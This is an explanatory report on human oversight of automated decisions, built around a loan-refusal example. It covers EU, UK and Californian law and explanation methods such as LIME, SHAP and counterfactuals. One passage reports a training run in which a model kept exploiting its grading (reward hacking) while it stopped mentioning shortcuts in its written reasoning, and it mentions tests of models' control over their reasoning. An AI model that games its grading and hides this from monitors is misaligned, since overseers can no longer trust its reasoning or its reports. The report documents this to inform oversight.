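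In the original case, the bank runs the model itself. The gap that worried the Court is smaller here, because the same organisation holds the score and the file and makes the final decision. The bank could argue that the only question is whether its officer's involvement was meaningful. The applicant could reply that the Court looked at how a low score affects a person, and that a score of 0.46 has the same effect whoever calculated it. The applicant's argument seems stronger if officers almost never depart from the score, but it is much weaker if they do so whenever a file gives them a good reason.

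### Uber's automatic deactivations

The Dutch data protection authority's case against Uber is about whether a human was involved at all. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it suspended and removed drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, made through a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

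The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Deactivated drivers lost their income from the platform. CNIL, the French regulator, cooperated on the case and refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. The Dutch authority ruled that Uber had breached the prohibition on solely automated decisions and had told drivers too little about its use of them. It also found that Uber had since stopped the violations.

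Uber disputes much of this. Sterling (2026), in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports Uber's reply that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares, were usually brief. It also said that it had never automated permanent deactivation, which contradicts the regulator. Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 drivers deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, so it is a poor guide to how many drivers the systems suspended.

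Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4% of turnover. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling yet.

Even if Uber did let drivers dispute suspensions, a later review would not make the original suspension a human decision. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at these decisions first. A bank that refused loans automatically and employed people only to hear appeals would likewise need one of Article 22's exceptions. But the Uber decision gives little guidance on hurried or passive reviewers, because the authority found no human reviewer in that case.

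### What the AI Act requires of the software and the bank

The EU's AI Act instead regulates what is available to the person overseeing a system. Its Annex III lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so the Act's stricter rules apply to the bank's model whether or not the final decision is solely automated.

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider. The software company must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable them to:

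- understand what it can and can't do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. To the extent it controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A single wrong income figure doesn't clearly breach that last duty, though the GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate.

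Neither the provider of an AI system nor the organisation using it can provide effective oversight alone, and sometimes the provider doesn't know enough to do its part. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine hiring software built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The firm selling the software must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. Punzi and colleagues argue that this lack of transparency also affects the employer, who may struggle to maintain meaningful oversight. A lender that bought a credit tool built this way would have the same problem.

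Statutes rarely name a cognitive bias, but Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) traces the idea to research on cockpit crews and considers it most relevant in administration where an official works alongside an automated process. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although its causes include the context of use, which the deployer controls. They also question whether the law should target awareness rather than the bias itself, and point out that such a requirement is hard to enforce.

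The loan case supports them. The software company could put a banner on every screen reminding officers not to over-rely on the score, then argue that it had enabled awareness, even if the bank gave officers twenty seconds per file. An inspector could check for the banner but would find it much harder to show that an officer had over-relied on a particular score. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers be accountable. This would at least give the inspector something to measure, such as how often officers catch planted errors.

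Complying with the AI Act doesn't settle whether a decision is solely automated under the GDPR. The bank's system may let officers override it, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires, but if they approve its refusals without reviewing them, those refusals would still be solely automated.

### A later start date, and a proposed change to Article 22

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a loan officer who lacks training or authority can't cite a breach of Article 26, but Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

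In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed amending Article 22 itself. The present text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission's version would instead state when such decisions are allowed. It would keep the same three grounds, but an organisation could rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have taken the decision.

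This would make a considerable difference to lenders. Anyone challenging an automated refusal can now argue that automation wasn't necessary for the contract, because banks granted loans with human staff for centuries. The proposal would remove that argument. It would keep the word "solely", so the status of a decision with a passive reviewer would remain as uncertain as it is now. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package of data protection changes. The current Article 22 applies until the Council and the European Parliament adopt a common text.

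### The United Kingdom's two routes

Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have applied in place of Article 22. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. If an officer looks only at the score, their involvement is unlikely to count as meaningful.

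The UK restricts automated decisions less than the EU does. A UK bank using ordinary data can generally refuse loans automatically without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, provided it supplies the safeguards in Article 22C: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Article 22B sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about our applicant's hospital stay. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation, without a new Act, which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

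The Article 22C safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, as in the EU. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule of public law covers some of the decisions these safeguards leave out. The rule comes from *Tameside*, a 1970s case about school admissions. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the new council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. But he had not established whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. Lord Diplock considered that the education secretary had not taken reasonable steps to obtain the information he needed to answer the legal question.

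The duty to inquire therefore concerns what an official finds out before deciding. Huq argues that when an AI system materially influences a decision, the official should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far the official must inquire would depend on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly says in *AI in local decision making* that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

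The duty is undemanding. Under later cases, the authority chooses its inquiries, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with them, not merely because further questions would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where important interests are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on information about it. Huq may well be right in principle, but a council that had read one favourable accuracy report could still be hard to challenge.

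*Tameside* binds public authorities, so it does not help a private bank's customers. If a council ran a hardship loan scheme with the same model, its officials would probably have to know whether anyone had tested the model on applicants like theirs. They would not automatically be at fault for one wrong income record that nobody had reason to doubt. The case against them would be stronger if they knew that such records were often wrong and never checked them.

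Public law also had rules against rubber-stamping long before AI. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, recalls a 1992 case about a home secretary who rubber-stamped other people's advice. Sales suggests that an official may lawfully use an automated system if they can show meaningful oversight, authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all the relevant data. These conditions are almost the same as those in the EU guidelines on Article 22, but here they serve the rule that when Parliament gives a decision to a particular official, that official must not hand it to someone or something else.

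Sales would also have courts examine whether the official considered the system's accuracy in live use and the importance of factors outside the model. A public lender's officer who refused to hear about a hospital stay because the model had no field for it would have difficulty showing the second. Sales's lecture and Huq's article are not judgments, and it is not yet clear how strictly courts will apply these ideas to AI advice.

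### California's corroboration rule

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, is more specific about what the person must do. It covers employers' decisions to discipline or dismiss employees and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system for these decisions. If an employer relies "primarily" on a system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if it can't corroborate it or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

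"Primarily" covers more decisions than "solely", because an employer can rely mainly on a score even when a manager takes a genuine part in the decision. In enforcement proceedings under the law, once someone has shown that the employer used a system for such a decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This will be difficult for an employer that has no records of what its reviewers did.

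The law's weak point is that a reviewer may corroborate an output with the data that produced it, as well as with personnel files, examples of the employee's work or witness interviews. An earlier version would have required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post critical of the law, objects that a reviewer can now check the machine's work using the machine's own numbers.

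The objection is partly right. Rechecking the same data can expose a mistake in how the system interpreted it. If a system flags a warehouse worker as idle for an hour, the scanner log may show that the scanner was switched off for repairs. But if the log itself is wrong, rereading it will only seem to confirm the result. Our applicant's file is itself wrong, so a reviewer who checked the model's input of €2,100 against it would find the same figure.

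The final version is narrower in other ways. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue under the law, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" and took "deactivation" out of the main rules. The law therefore seems unlikely to help app-based drivers who work as independent contractors, even though automatic deactivation led to the fine on Uber.

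### What each test would require of the loan officer

These rules would place quite different demands on the officer with our applicant's file:

| Rule | Would it apply to this loan? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless the officer's involvement is meaningful | To count as meaningfully involved: power and competence to change the result, and consideration of all relevant data |
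| SCHUFA | Yes if the bank draws strongly on an outside agency's score; arguably if it draws strongly on its own | To keep the score from counting as the decision: real departures from low scores across many files, which one officer can't guarantee |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 | An officer with the training, authority and support to interpret and override the score |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | If the lender were in the UK | To avoid the safeguards for automated decisions: a meaningful part in the decision, judged partly by how far profiling determined it |
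| *Tameside* | Only if the lender were a public body | Reasonable steps to obtain the information needed, including, on Huq's argument, information about the model |
| SB 947 | No, but an employer's reviewer would face it | Support for the decision, from the system's own data or elsewhere |

An officer could satisfy several of these tests and still refuse the applicant on the wrong income. "All the relevant data" most naturally means the data the bank already has, which includes the incorrect income of €2,100. *Tameside* comes closest to requiring the officer to ask for a payslip, because it concerns information the decision-maker does not yet have, but it doesn't bind a private bank. Under the AI Act, much would depend on the software company's instructions. If the company warned in them that income records are often out of date, an officer with the necessary competence would know to ask,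 and the bank would have to allow enough time for a reply.

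## Interpretability, explanation and justification

From December 2027, the AI Act will require the bank to assign oversight to people who can interpret the model's output. That is difficult if nobody can tell the loan officer where 0.46 came from. Software companies offer "explainable" or "transparent" AI as the remedy, but people use these words to mean several different things.

An interpretable model is one a person can follow from the inputs to the output. If a model is too complicated for that, a separate method can produce a post hoc explanation of a single output, such as "recorded income lowered this estimate by ten points". A justification gives reasons why the decision was right. General transparency means information about the system as a whole, such as which data the bank feeds into the model and how many approved borrowers later default.

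A bank can provide any one of these without the others. A ten-line scoring table is interpretable to the bank, but applicants learn nothing from it if the bank keeps it secret. A company could also publish every weight in a neural network without helping readers understand it. Even the small network in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), trained to predict law students' grades from three facts about each student, had 941 weights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for functions that are merely proprietary, which disclosure alone would make understandable.

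### A true cause can be a bad reason

Suppose the officer asks why the system recommended refusal and learns that the recorded income of €2,100 was too low for approval. This explanation is accurate, because the system would have recommended approval with €2,600 on file and everything else the same. But it doesn't justify refusing the applicant, because the recorded income is wrong. An explanation only has to be true of what the model did with the file, whereas a justification also has to be true of the applicant.

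Correcting the facts behind a decision doesn't always make it justified. Wachter and colleagues point out that a statement about what a belief depends on need not reflect reality, and give the example of someone who thinks a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. It may be true that the believer would have distrusted a Sagittarius, but this explains the belief without supporting it, even if the person's birthday is correct.

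The applicant's old missed payment is a less clear case. Missed payments tend to predict default, so the bank has some reason to count it, but that reason is much weaker if the applicant missed the payment because they were in hospital. People can therefore disagree about whether the refusal was right even when the explanation and the recorded fact are both true.

A refusal can also be right for reasons unrelated to the model. If the officer learned that the applicant had taken out a large loan elsewhere last week, that might be good grounds to refuse. It would still be false to say that the model recommended refusal because of that loan. Anyone who has to give reasons afterwards will be tempted to offer the best reason available instead of the actual cause.

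### A model small enough to read

The simplest way to know what caused an output is to use a model that people can work through by hand. Suppose the bank's model were this invented table, in which each point is one percentage point of estimated repayment probability:

| Item on file | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting points | 40 |
| Monthly income under €2,000 | 0 |
| Monthly income €2,000 to €2,399 | 10 |
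| Monthly income €2,400 to €2,599 | 15 |
| Monthly income €2,600 or more | 19 |
| A missed payment on record | −9 |
| Five years or more with the same employer | 5 |

Our applicant has a missed payment and a long-standing job, so the total is 40 + 10 − 9 + 5 = 46. With the correct income, it is 55. The officer can see which line would change if the income were wrong, and that there is no line for hospital stays.

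People have drawn up such tables by hand for about a century, and doctors use hundreds of them. A table can also come from machine learning. Rudin describes algorithms that search for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where size might be the number of lines and λ is the price of an extra one. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a line only if that cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the number of possible tables is enormous, but an algorithm of this type found the best short list of rules for a Florida criminal justice dataset in under a minute.

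A model can be simple in form and still be hard to interpret. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds of features contribute, even if every weight can be inspected. They add that interpretability depends on the audience, since a specialist may be able to read a diagram of probabilities that would baffle a loan officer.

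The table would have led to the same refusal for our applicant. It makes the income error easier to find, but someone still has to compare the figure with a payslip.

### Explaining a model from outside

Now suppose the bank's model combines hundreds of facts in ways nobody can follow. Several methods explain a single output by running the model on altered versions of the file and recording how the output changes.

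Ribeiro and colleagues proposed one called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The software makes thousands of variants of the applicant's file, with a higher income here and no missed payment there, and gets the model's output for each. It gives more weight to the variants that most resemble the real file. Then it fits a simple linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few features, and presents the coefficients as the explanation. In symbols, the explanation of file x is

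ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ].

Here f is the bank's model, G is a family of simple models and g is one of them. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, so the method looks for a formula that is both accurate near x and short. The inaccuracy L is a weighted sum of squared errors,

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z is a variant of the file, z′ is the same variant in terms a person can read, and π_x(z) is its closeness to x. For our applicant, the result might be that each extra €100 of income adds about 1.8 percentage points.

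LIME can reveal that a model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" belonged to the atheism group. Judged by accuracy alone, the classifier would have seemed fine. But LIME samples the variants randomly, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this makes its output uncertain. A straight line may also fit the model badly, even close to the applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting how well the line fits.

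Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) use them to divide a prediction among features, in a method called SHAP. It starts from the model's average output, adds the facts about an applicant one by one, and credits each fact with the change it makes. However, the credit often depends on the order in which the facts are added.

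In a simplified version with two features, a typical applicant scores 0.62. A low income alone lowers the score to 0.54, a missed payment alone lowers it to 0.58, and the two together lower it to 0.46. If income is counted first, it accounts for 8 points of the fall and the missed payment for the other 8. If the missed payment is counted first, it accounts for 4 points and income for 12. The Shapley values are the averages over both orders, −10 for income and −6 for the missed payment, which add up to the full fall of 16 points. With 20 features there are more than two quintillion orders, so software usually has to estimate the averages.

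Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive way to divide up a prediction that meets three reasonable conditions. The contributions must add up to the actual output, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes to depend on it at least as much as before. But an officer could easily misread the −10 for income as meaning that correcting the income would add 10 points. Entering €2,600 adds 9, and entering the typical applicant's income would add 12.

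An anchor is a rule that is enough to fix the output. *Anchors*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, describes these rules as local, "sufficient" conditions for a prediction. In the scoring table, "income under €2,400 and a missed payment" is a perfect anchor, because nobody who meets both conditions can score above 46, whatever their employment record. For a complicated model, the software estimates a rule's precision, the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same output as the applicant. An earlier version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looks for the shortest rule whose precision is high enough.

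The method is least helpful in close cases. According to *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023), anchors near a model's decision boundary can become complex or apply to very few cases. An applicant who scores 0.46, just under a threshold of 0.50, might get a rule with eight conditions that applies to almost no one else.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues search for an altered file x′ using

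argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ],

where y′ is the output the applicant wanted and d is the distance between the two files. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises straying from the real file. In practice, the software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. For d, they suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people and adding up the results. This tends to produce an answer that changes only one or two features, which is much easier to put in a letter.

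If the estimate rises evenly between €2,100 and €2,600, an income of €2,300 gives just under 0.50 and €2,400 gives about 0.51. So the bank could write, "If your recorded income had been €2,400, we would have approved the loan." The applicant, who earns €2,600, would notice at once that something was wrong.

Other counterfactuals are also true. In the Shapley example, an applicant with the same low income and no missed payment scores 0.54, so the bank could also write that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment. The applicant would then have no reason to question the income figure. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals for a related reason, which is that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful to know about.

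### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly represents how the model produced its output. No post hoc method guarantees this, and people measure it in different ways. Ribeiro and colleagues require only local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour near the case in question. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses two measures, sufficiency and consistency. Sufficiency is the probability that other cases to which the explanation applies get the same output, which for anchors is the same as precision. Consistency measures whether cases that receive the same explanation also get the same output. If a bank gave "short credit history" as the explanation for 80 refusals and 20 approvals, its explanations would score badly on consistency.

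These measures all compare outputs, so an explanation can score well on them while being wrong about how the model works. In Rudin's criminal justice example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model built to imitate it might use race and get nearly all the same answers. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then match the first model's predictions but be wrong about how it works, since race was never one of its inputs.

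Another question is how much anyone can conclude from a faithful explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from all the models the bank might be using that would give this applicant the same output. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how those models could behave on other cases. More exactly, there must be some chance that, on a random sample of cases, the models that also fit the explanation can produce fewer patterns of decisions than the full set can.

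They prove that common explanations fail this test if the model can be arbitrarily complex. The applicant whose letter mentions €2,400 will naturally assume that €2,600 would also have been enough, but a sufficiently erratic model could approve at €2,400 and refuse at €2,600. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change, and Shapley values and anchors are informative for decision trees of limited depth.

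Real credit models are probably much less erratic than the proof allows, but the applicant cannot check this. The bank could help by building the model so that a higher income never lowers the estimate, and by saying so in the letter. The applicant's assumption about €2,600 would then be safe.

### The case for using only interpretable models

Rudin thinks that explaining black boxes is a mistake in high-stakes decisions, and that organisations should use interpretable models from the start. One of Rudin's arguments is that every post hoc explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is wrong for one case in ten, the person reading it can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

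COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and could allow for it, as our loan officer could with the hospital stay. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of inputs and the errors are independent, about 73% of assessments contain at least one error, compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs.

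The case for interpretable models also depends on their accuracy. Lundberg and Lee describe a tension between accuracy and interpretability, because complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. Rudin argues that there is often no significant difference in accuracy for data in tables with meaningful columns. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was as accurate as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct the data and improve the predictions.

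The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that it would be interpretable if it weren't secret. Beating it therefore doesn't show that three rules can match the best complex model. The grid project is more relevant, but it is a single project described by someone who worked on it.

A difference of one percentage point in accuracy can also matter. At a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year, it means 1,000 more wrong decisions, and those applicants might reasonably prefer a correct decision that nobody can explain. Rudin's formula includes this trade-off, since λ is the accuracy one would give up for a shorter model. The case for interpretable models therefore has to be that they usually lose almost no accuracy, and a bank can measure that loss on its own data.

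Later work offers some support. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that there are always many models with almost identical performance, and that developers may choose among them on other grounds, including interpretability. If one of the bank's equally accurate models is a short table, the bank loses no accuracy by choosing it. But having many good models doesn't guarantee that any of them is short. Günther and colleagues support the other half of the argument with their finding that post hoc explanations are most informative for models that are already fairly simple.

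Critics can also question whether readable models lead people to better judgements. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which choosing mainly features that people considered fair made an algorithm slightly more racially biased and less accurate. They also worry that a duty to convey a model's internal logic to laypeople could rule out many standard methods. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing effort to build, but considers this effort small compared with the consequences of a flawed model in a court or hospital.

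Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger one would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal is hard to object to in lending, where the data is already in tables and the comparison takes little work. It would also replace a general argument about accuracy with a figure for each bank. The case is less clear for scans and free text, where complex models have had large advantages. Rudin agrees that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

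### The reasons a language model writes

Language models can still have this problem, even though they can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences. Suppose the bank has one read an applicant's statements and recommend a decision, and it writes, "Income is low relative to the requested amount, so I recommend refusal." This looks like the account a human colleague would give, but it is another output of the model and may leave out whatever led the model to recommend refusal.

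The bank can test this by changing one thing that shouldn't affect the model's recommendation. It could submit the same file twice, adding a note to the second copy that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the recommendation changes from approval to refusal, the written reasons are not faithful if they still mention only income. Passing the test doesn't show that the reasons are complete, because the bank has only tested for the influence it thought of.

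Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

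In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. This run was small, was not part of any production model, and did not involve lending. Still, if a bank's model keeps citing applicants' postcodes, the bank should be wary of penalising the word "postcode" in the written reasons, because this might only teach the model to stop mentioning it.

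How easily a model could do this depends partly on how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, does better on a test of this ability, called CoTControl, than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. The ability makes a model's written reasoning weaker evidence, though having it doesn't mean that a model uses it to hide anything.

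Another approach is to translate the model's internal activity into words. A bank would still face the problem of faithfulness, because the translation is itself a post hoc explanation that someone has to check against the model.

### What each reader needs

The loan officer needs to know when to doubt the output. For our applicant, "income contributed −10" is less useful than "this recommendation would change if income were €2,400, and nobody has verified the income". The officer also needs a list of what the model leaves out, because an explanation of the score will not include a hospital stay that was never an input. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviews research and finds that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task, and that explanations can also lead them to over-rely on a system. Whether explanations improve officers'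 decisions has to be tested in experiments.

Wachter and colleagues say an explanation can help a decision subject understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. One letter may not do all three. "With an income of €2,400 you would have been approved" is useful advice to someone who really earns €2,100 and could work more hours. Our applicant mainly needs to see the income the bank has on file. An explanation alone may not prove that the decision was wrong, but the applicant can compare the €2,100 on file with a payslip without knowing anything about the model.

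An auditor needs access to the model and to many cases. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest provider can manipulate explanations and that auditing them afterwards is hard, so an auditor should be able to run the model instead of relying on the bank's letters. Even when the bank is honest, a few letters can fail to reveal a pattern. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are likely to be better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias. In their law school example, they generated counterfactuals for five students. For both Black students, the change that would have produced an average predicted score included being white. For the three white students, the counterfactuals changed only the entrance exam score, so an auditor who read only those three would have found no sign that the model used race.

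## How well people review AI advice, and what helps them

A loan officer who reviews the model's recommendations can raise the bank's accuracy by correcting wrong ones and lower it by overturning right ones. Suppose the model errs at rate e, and the officer corrects a share h of its errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct recommendations. Review then changes accuracy by

e × h − (1 − e) × f.

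An officer who catches half of a model's errors can still lower overall accuracy by overriding correct recommendations. Suppose the model is right on 980 of 1,000 applications, and the officer wrongly overrides 5% of the correct recommendations. The officer fixes 10 of the 20 errors but introduces 49 new ones, so accuracy falls from 98% to 94.1%.

Review raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, and in this batch 10 out of 59 are. Accuracy stays the same when f = e × h / (1 − e), where f is the share of correct recommendations the officer wrongly overrides, e is the AI's error rate, and h is the share of errors the officer catches. For an officer who catches half of the errors, f would have to be about 1% here, or ten wrong overrides in 980 correct recommendations.

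The formula weights all mistakes equally. The 10 corrections would make up for the 49 mistakes if fixing a wrong decision did 4.9 times as much good as spoiling a correct one did harm. That may well be true in cancer screening, where a false alarm leads to another scan but a miss can delay diagnosis, though it is harder to argue for ordinary loans.

### Why a better model needs a more reluctant reviewer

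Signal detection theory explains what has gone wrong. In its terms, h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. The officer feels some suspicion about each file. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but some right ones arouse more than some wrong ones. The officer overrides a recommendation whenever suspicion passes a cutoff.

How well the officer tells the groups apart is a separate matter from where the cutoff lies. The theory measures the first with

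d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations. For this officer, d′ is 0 − (−1.64), or 1.64. The officer could keep the same d′ and move the cutoff, but a higher cutoff lowers both h and f.

The best cutoff depends on how common errors are. On the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, an officer with this d′ who reviews a 98% accurate model would do best to override so rarely that they catch only about 6% of the errors. They would spoil fewer than one in 1,000 correct recommendations, and accuracy would rise from 98% to about 98.05%. If the model were only 80% accurate, the officer's original behaviour would be almost ideal. In 1,000 cases, they would fix 100 of 200 errors and spoil 40 of 800 correct recommendations, raising accuracy to 86%.

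So an officer who improved decisions last year can make them worse after a software upgrade, even if the officer hasn't changed. Overriding less often would prevent this harm, but the officer would then add almost nothing. To add much to a good model, the officer needs a higher d′, and better information is the surest way to get it. For example, an officer who checks the recorded €2,100 against a payslip hardly needs to sense which files are suspicious.

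Automation bias lowers h, because the reviewer lets errors through. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition of the bias that covers omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises f, because people reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results.

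A low h does not prove automation bias, though. Our loan officer followed a wrong recommendation because nothing in the file contradicted it. To show bias, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have done without the advice, or at least what evidence the reviewer had.

### What 1,411 professionals did with fair and biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested both tendencies on people who hire and lend for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back.

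The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality and were less accurate. In the lending version, accuracy was 84.5% for the fair model and 91.7% for the generic one. Both figures come from cross-validation, since the team kept no separate test set.

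Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. The screen showed a grade for each applicant on every characteristic and overall, and participants knew whether their system used gender and nationality. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The participants made little use of the advice. Even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model, but those who received AI advice earned no more than those who didn't. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

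Although the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice, it changed whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians. Human oversight did not stop that model's bias from affecting their choices.

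These two results are compatible, because a slight push in the same direction across thousands of choices can reverse an average. But they make the experiment hard to sum up in a single term. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This fits the low rate at which participants followed the AI, but someone who distrusts a system in general can still absorb some of its bias. Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with AI as without it.

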